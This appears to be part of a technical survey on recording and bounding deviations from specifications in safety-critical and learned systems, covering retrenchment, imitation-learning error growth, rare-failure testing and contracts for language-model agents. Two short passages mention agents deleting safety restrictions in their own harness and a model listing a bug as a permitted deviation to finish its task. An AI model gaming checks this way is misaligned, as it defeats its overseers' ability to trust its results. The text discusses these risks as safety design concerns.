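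Regressions on tasks that used to succeed are easier to guard against, because a developer can measure them. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose accepting a change only if the gain on tasks that used to fail is large enough and the average change on tasks that used to succeed is small enough. In the example with 100 cases, the gain is 8 out of 100, and the change on tasks that used to succeed is 3 out of 90, or 3.3%. A developer who allows a change of at most 2% would reject the new version, although its average is higher. The rule is more tolerant than relative correctness, which allows no losses.

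The rule also subtracts the possible measurement errors, and the error levels again add up over the series. It needs new reference data after each accepted change. If the developer allows a 2% change on the tasks where an agent already succeeds, and measurement errors total 3 percentage points, the rule cannot certify any improvement for an agent that succeeds on more than about 95% of its tasks, because it treats the whole allowance as a possible loss. Cai and colleagues give another rule that measures each candidate's actual losses and can certify improvements above this limit.

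Each safety property needs its own test, and improving one property can damage another. *SHE* (2026) reports that updates which made some protective harnesses harder to attack could also make them less safe when nobody was attacking, or less useful during an attack. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) adds that one accepted update may alter several parts of a harness, so a single verdict on the whole update can hide the change that matters for safety. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls for safety conditions that every version must satisfy, separate regression tests, and a way to undo changes. Even with these measures, an average over a few thousand tests provides little information about very rare failures.

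An agent that edits its own harness may delete the safety restrictions written there. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) therefore keeps its safeguards, including isolated test environments and a scan for cheating attempts, where the agent cannot modify them. It recommends the same separation for deployed agents, and a review of the rewritten code before anyone uses it.

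## What the cases share and where they differ

In all nine cases, an engineer keeps a specification that the component does not strictly meet. The cases range from a queue with a single one-line concession to agents that rewrite their own code.

| Case | Record | Bound | Assumption about inputs | Combination | Who accepts the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-place queue | what a full queue does | none | the within relation | exact only between exceptions | supplier and customer |
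| Finite buffer | the step that fixes the size | distance from the unlimited buffer | none, or a distribution of programs | distances add | the engineer who picks the metric and size |
| Mondex purse | four differences between card and models | chance of a code collision, argued outside the proof | nobody can forge a message | security properties survive exact refinement | bank and evaluators |
| Digital controller | the effect of sampling | gap between the two positions | both models receive matching inputs | precisions add | control engineer |
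| Unreliable hardware | operations that may fail | chance of a wrong result, for every input | none, if the fault rates are right | reliabilities multiply | developer, after quality experiments |
| ACAS Xu | disagreements with the table | score errors and some exact properties | states within a stated range | small score errors can still end in a collision | researchers, by comparison with the table |
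| TaxiNet | error rates for each true state | chance of leaving the taxiway | images resemble the test images | valid if successive errors are independent | nobody yet |
| Emergency braking | contracts and their evidence | chance of breaking a contract | simulated traffic resembles real traffic | failure probabilities add | regulator |
| Self-modifying agents | each change and its test result | chance of ever accepting a useless change | test items are random draws from one pool | error levels add up to a fixed budget | developer who sets the rule |

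A proof can show that a component stays within a limit, but somebody has to choose the limit. The assumptions about inputs vary more, from a queue having space, which a program can check before every call, to next winter's camera images following the same distribution as last summer's, which nobody can check in advance.

### Combining deviations

Refinements chain without loss. Retrenchments also chain, but their concessions grow. Banach, Jeske and Poppleton (2008), in *Composition Mechanisms for Retrenchment*, give the rule for a model that retrenches a second model, which itself retrenches a third. Let G₁, O₁ and C₁ be the retrieve relation, output relation and concession of one retrenchment, and G₂, O₂ and C₂ those of the other, all evaluated after the step. The combined concession is

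(G₁ ∧ O₁ ; C₂) ∨ (C₁ ; G₂ ∧ O₂) ∨ (C₁ ; C₂),

where each semicolon links the two relations through a state and output of the middle model. Either one retrenchment has an exception and the other does not, or both do.

Suppose a programmer builds the ten-place queue out of bytes, which can only hold numbers up to 255. If a caller tries to put in a larger number, the byte queue stays unchanged and outputs TOO LARGE. The first retrenchment goes from the unlimited multiset to the ten-place queue, and the second goes from the ten-place queue to the byte queue. A put can then go wrong in three ways.

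| Numbers in the queue | New number | Multiset | Ten-place queue | Byte queue | Concessions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to nine | 300 | gains 300 | gains 300 | unchanged, TOO LARGE | second |
| ten | 7 | gains 7 | Overflow, FULL | Overflow, FULL | first |
| ten | 300 | gains 300 | Overflow, FULL | unchanged, TOO LARGE | both |

In the last row, the output shows that the number is too large but not that the queue is full. A reader of the two separate retrenchments could easily miss this. If the byte queue checked for a full queue first, it would output FULL and the third case could never occur. The general formula would still include that case, so someone would have to notice that it is impossible and remove it.

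If one concession has *a* clauses and the other has *b*, their combination has (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) − 1, the same count as in Banach and Bozzano's fault trees. A chain of *n* retrenchments with one exception each has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 31 for five retrenchments and 1,023 for ten. The combined retrenchment covers a pair of states and inputs only if some state and input of the middle model satisfy both within relations, so coverage can shrink with every step.

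Running two operations in sequence causes a different problem, because the first may end in a state that the retrenchment does not cover. Banach and colleagues therefore allow only starting points from which the first operation is certain to leave the states related and the second operation's within relation true. For the ten-place queue, two puts in a row qualify if the queue starts with at most nine numbers. Eleven puts qualify only if the queue starts empty, and twelve never qualify.

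An engineer can also work in the opposite direction and split one coarse retrenchment into several finer ones, as Poppleton and Banach (2003) do in *Structuring Retrenchments in B by Decomposition*. The split can separate behaviour that refines the abstract model from behaviour that refines it only approximately or not at all. For put, the obvious split is between a queue with room and a full one.

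The other relations describe a combination with a single number, calculated from the numbers for its parts. Distances add, by the triangle inequality. Failure probabilities add whether or not the failures are independent, and reliabilities multiply if they are. Ten steps with an error of at most 0.01 each give a total error of at most 0.1. This total is much easier to handle than 1,023 combinations, but it does not describe what happens when something goes wrong.

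### How errors grow in a closed loop

Adding up errors step by step can greatly underestimate their effect in a closed loop. Research on imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's decisions, shows by how much. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program only on situations that the expert encountered.

Suppose the program disagrees with the expert with probability at most ε at each step of the expert's runs. A run lasts T steps, and a step costs nothing if all is well and at most 1 otherwise. The program stays on the expert's path until its first mistake. The chance that this mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and it can spoil that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected cost is therefore at most

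ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is on the order of εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is about 5 lost steps. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, it would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the run raises the bound from 5 to 20. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains this quadratic growth as the inability to get back on track after a mistake.

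The chance of making any mistake is still at most εT, provided the tests used situations from the expert's own runs. The quadratic term matters when a mistake has lasting effects, like a wrong turn in ACAS Xu, but not when the first mistake is already an accident.

Growth is slower if the program can recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a method in which the expert shows what to do in situations the program reaches, and these answers are added to the training data. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), DAgger's bound grows in proportion to μT instead of T², where μ is an upper limit on the loss from a single mistake if the expert takes over afterwards. With μ = 5, the bound of 5 lost steps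 in the example would fall to about 0.5.

This improvement depends on the environment. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that asking the expert does not help in the worst case, because in some environments a learner cannot recover from a mistake. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) adds that experiments favouring methods like DAgger usually do not separate the effect of asking the expert from the effect of the error measure used in training.

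Errors can also grow faster than T². *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in smooth systems that are easy to control. Longer demonstrations by the expert do not prevent this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) relates the problem to stability, the property that distinguished the two carts in the digital controller example. Its remedies are to choose several actions at a time and to collect demonstrations that go beyond the expert's usual path.

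An engineer who has only a per-step error rate can predict little about a long run, because the total error over T steps may grow like T, T² or an exponential. The growth rate depends on the system around the component, so it can't be found by testing the component alone.

### Failures too rare to test for

For the most critical functions of an airliner, engineers aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that nobody can demonstrate such a low rate for software by testing alone, even when the test inputs represent real use perfectly.

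If a system fails at a constant rate, the 3/n rule applies to hours as well as tests. Showing that the rate is at most one failure in a billion hours, at 95% confidence, therefore takes about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would need 340 years. A million cars driven for an hour a day would accumulate the hours in about eight years, but the software could not change during that time, and passengers would be exposed to any failures.

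Engineers can need fewer tests if they have good reason to trust a component. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a program has no faults, perhaps because they have proved most of it correct. Suppose also that any fault would make it fail at least once in 10,000 uses. After 50,000 uses without a failure, the probability that the program is perfect rises to about 99.3%, and a perfect program will not fail however long it runs. This conclusion depends on both starting judgements, and a fault that causes a failure only once in a million uses would invalidate the second.

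This argument does not suit learned components. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that with machine learning "the failures are too easy to find" for anyone to believe a real-world model might be perfect. If the starting probability of perfection is close to zero, no realistic number of successful tests will make it large.

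In simulation, ten thousand computers that each run at a thousand times real speed would cover three billion hours of driving in under two weeks. But the simulator has to model rare events accurately. If it leaves out a hazard that causes an accident once in 100 million hours, the true accident rate is at least ten times the target, however many simulated hours pass without a failure.

Redundancy divides the target between several components. If two channels each fail once in 30,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. Testing each channel for 90,000 hours is feasible with a hundred copies. But if one failure in a thousand also disables the other channel, both fail about once in 30 million hours, thirty times as often. Ruling out such a slight dependence by testing would take about 90 million hours.

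AI agents' failures can be strongly linked. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports an experiment in which one agent handed its work to another, with both running the same language model. The agents failed on 39% and 37% of 6,000 missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. When the first agent ran a model from a different company, the expected figure was 14.0% and the observed figure was 33.1%. Some of the overlap may come from the handoff, since bad work by the first agent makes the second one's task harder. The paper also reports strong overlap in failures between agents that worked separately.

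The same dependence has the opposite effect in a chain where both agents must succeed. Multiplying the two success rates from the same-model experiment gives 38%, but both agents succeeded on 60% of missions. Multiplying rates as if the agents were independent therefore underestimates the reliability of such a chain, although it overestimates the reliability gained from a backup.

A statistical model of the dependence can make matters worse. The same researchers simulated three components whose failures did not fit a standard model, although the model matched every component and every pair perfectly. Its 95% lower bounds on the chance that all three succeed were correct in only 36% of trials with 250 missions and 1% of trials with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value. Their own method assumes no such model and uses measurements of how often groups of components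 succeed together. In a set of 717 missions, four agents all succeeded 53% of the time. The method guaranteed a rate of at least 25% from data on single agents and pairs, and at least 41% when data on groups of three were added.

### Contracts for language-model agents

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, combines a probability, a tolerated deviation and a time limit for recovery in one definition. A contract has preconditions, rules about the agent's state, rules about its actions, and recovery measures. Some rules are hard, such as never revealing personal data. Others are soft, such as keeping a professional tone, and the agent may break them briefly. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract over a session if, given the preconditions:

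- with probability at least p, it obeys every hard rule at every step
- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

A soft rule works somewhat like a concession with a deadline. Retrenchment lets a step end outside the retrieve relation and sets no limit on how long the two models stay outside it, while k limits how long each lapse lasts but not how often lapses happen. With k = 3, an agent could fall below the threshold on three steps out of every four and still satisfy the contract. δ counts broken rules and does not measure how serious a violation is.

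Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that obeys its rules with probability 0.99 at each step. Over 100 steps, it has a 37% chance of breaking no rules. If it recovers from 95% of its violations, the chance that it leaves none unrepaired is at least 95%. The second figure is higher because it counts a repaired violation as acceptable, which is reasonable for a lapse in tone but not for a leaked password, since the agent can't undo the disclosure.

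When agents work in a chain, their probabilities multiply and their deviations add. Five agents with a probability of 0.95 each and four handoffs with a probability of 0.98 each give about 0.71 for the whole chain. Multiplying the probabilities requires independence, which the sequel tested for and did not find. If each agent contributes a deviation of 0.02 and each handoff 0.01, the total deviation is 0.14. The time limit for the chain is the longest of the individual limits.

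The evidence for the framework comes from Bhardwaj's own benchmark and experiments. The software found every violation in the benchmark's 200 invented scenarios, but the violations were already marked. Bhardwaj acknowledges this circularity. If a scenario contains the entry "personal data detected: true", the software only has to read it, while in real use another program would have to detect the data.

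The experiments with real language models are more informative. They cover 1,980 financial advice sessions with seven models from six companies. In the main comparison, some agents received the contract's rules and a monitor that could prompt them to correct a response, while others received neither. Another language model judged both groups by the same rules.

| Average over seven models | With contract | Without contract |
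|---|---|---|
| Share of hard rules obeyed | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Share of soft rules obeyed | 82.9% | 98.2% |
| Soft violations per session of six turns | 6.15 | 0.10 |

The improvement on hard rules was statistically significant for two of the seven models, Mistral Large 3 (83.8% to 88.2%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (91.4% to 94.6%). On soft rules, the agents with contracts scored much worse. Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect" and compares it to a new test suite revealing bugs that were already there.

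The experiment does not support the reading that contracts revealed soft violations that were already occurring, because the same judge also checked the sessions without contracts and found almost none. Either the contracts made the agents worse at following soft rules, or the procedure treated the two groups differently. The agents with contracts broke about one soft rule per turn, and for some models this number hardly varied, which could mean that the judge kept marking the same rule as broken.

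A further experiment removed parts of the contract. Switching off recovery left the number of soft violations the same to two decimal places for all four models, although Bhardwaj describes the runs as separate sessions. An overall reliability score fell by about 0.21, but that score is partly calculated from recovery. The results therefore do not show that recovery reduced violations.

The tables also give the average share of rules obeyed, not p, which is the probability that a session has no hard violations. Mistral Large 3 obeyed 88% of its hard rules on average but broke them about four times per session, so its p could be close to zero. The definition is useful without these experiments, but testing it would require measuring p, preferably with rules and a judge supplied by someone else.

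A later proposal, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), specifies a set of acceptable outcomes, which may include declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Like the FULL message of the ten-place queue, these two outcomes are alternatives to normal success that the designer approved in advance.

### Statistical guarantees, exact proofs and written records

There is still no agreement on how engineers should treat learned components. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the scientific bodies that advise the US government, describes current practice. Engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, set safety requirements, and check that the system meets them. Many then present a safety case, which is an argument that the system is safe, with evidence for every claim.

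Learned components make it hard to turn requirements into something that can be checked. When a component processes camera images, the data have to serve as the specification, and the data are always incomplete. Formal methods can prove that a network tolerates certain small changes to an image, but they do not scale to large networks. Verification is therefore "forced to rely on testing", which includes estimating error rates and looking for misleading cues that the network relies on. One classifier, for example, distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background.

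The National Academies also point out a weakness in the assumptions behind guarantees. A system should not operate outside the conditions it was designed for, but recognising fog or an unfamiliar road may itself take a learned component. If that component fails to recognise them, the system keeps running when its guarantee no longer applies.

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that engineers should aim for provable statistical guarantees. They would measure the network's failure probability over its operating distribution, which matches a measure that an existing safety standard uses for other equipment. They would analyse both the whole system and the network, because analysing the network alone can miss risks from its surroundings. Some of the error may be impossible to remove, for example when two people label the same image differently and the network cannot agree with both.

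Their case is strong for camera images, where an exact specification is missing. It is weaker for ACAS Xu, where exact methods proved some properties of the networks and exhaustive search found collisions that random testing could easily have missed.

Bensalem and colleagues also argue that traditional verification is unlikely to cope with networks of millions or billions of neurons, since it already struggles with programs of several thousand lines. The point about programs has become weaker since language models began to write most of the proofs for projects like Lee and Kang's processor. Verification is still unlikely to cope with large vision networks, mainly because there is no exact statement for a language model to prove.

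Exact proof is worth keeping wherever a specification exists, even in a system with learned parts. In the braking study, replacing the proofs with tests would have increased the failure bound without any benefit.

Writing a deviation down is also useful when it has no bound. The Mondex concession for clearing codes gave no probability, but the bank learned from it that a collision could make a customer's money untraceable. A bank that knows this can keep a second copy of the log or set money aside for claims, which an error rate alone would not have suggested.

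A record also has limits in what the National Academies call open worlds, where systems encounter objects that nobody foresaw. Engineers cannot list such objects, but they can specify what the system does when its classification is uncertain. For example, a car that cannot identify something 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach until it can see better. This also works only some of the time, because a network may fail to detect that an object is new. It learns the features that separate the classes in its training data, and a new kind of object may differ from those classes in other features.

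### Who uses retrenchment?

Few people outside the original group seem to have adopted retrenchment. Déharbe and colleagues reported this in 2009, and there is little sign of change since. Banach published *Graded Refinement, Retrenchment, and Simulation* in a major software engineering journal in March 2023. Two years later, the publisher's page showed 196 downloads and no citations.

The best-known case studies are of conventional systems: the Mondex purse, braking trains, and the control of buildings in earthquakes. None has a learned component, and it is unclear whether anyone has applied retrenchment to a system that does. Attala's conformance relation and the contracts in the braking study serve a similar purpose to retrenchment, but neither uses a concession. Engineers who want to record deviations in learned components would therefore have to develop their own examples and probably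 their own tools.

AI-written proofs remove some of the work, and long chains of retrenchments could benefit most. A language model could go through the 1,023 combinations that ten steps produce and prove which ones can never occur, so a person would only have to read the rest.

Making proofs easier to produce also brings a new risk, because a language model that is allowed to edit the concession could finish its task by listing a bug as a permitted deviation. To prevent this, people would have to set the within relations and concessions first and approve any later changes.
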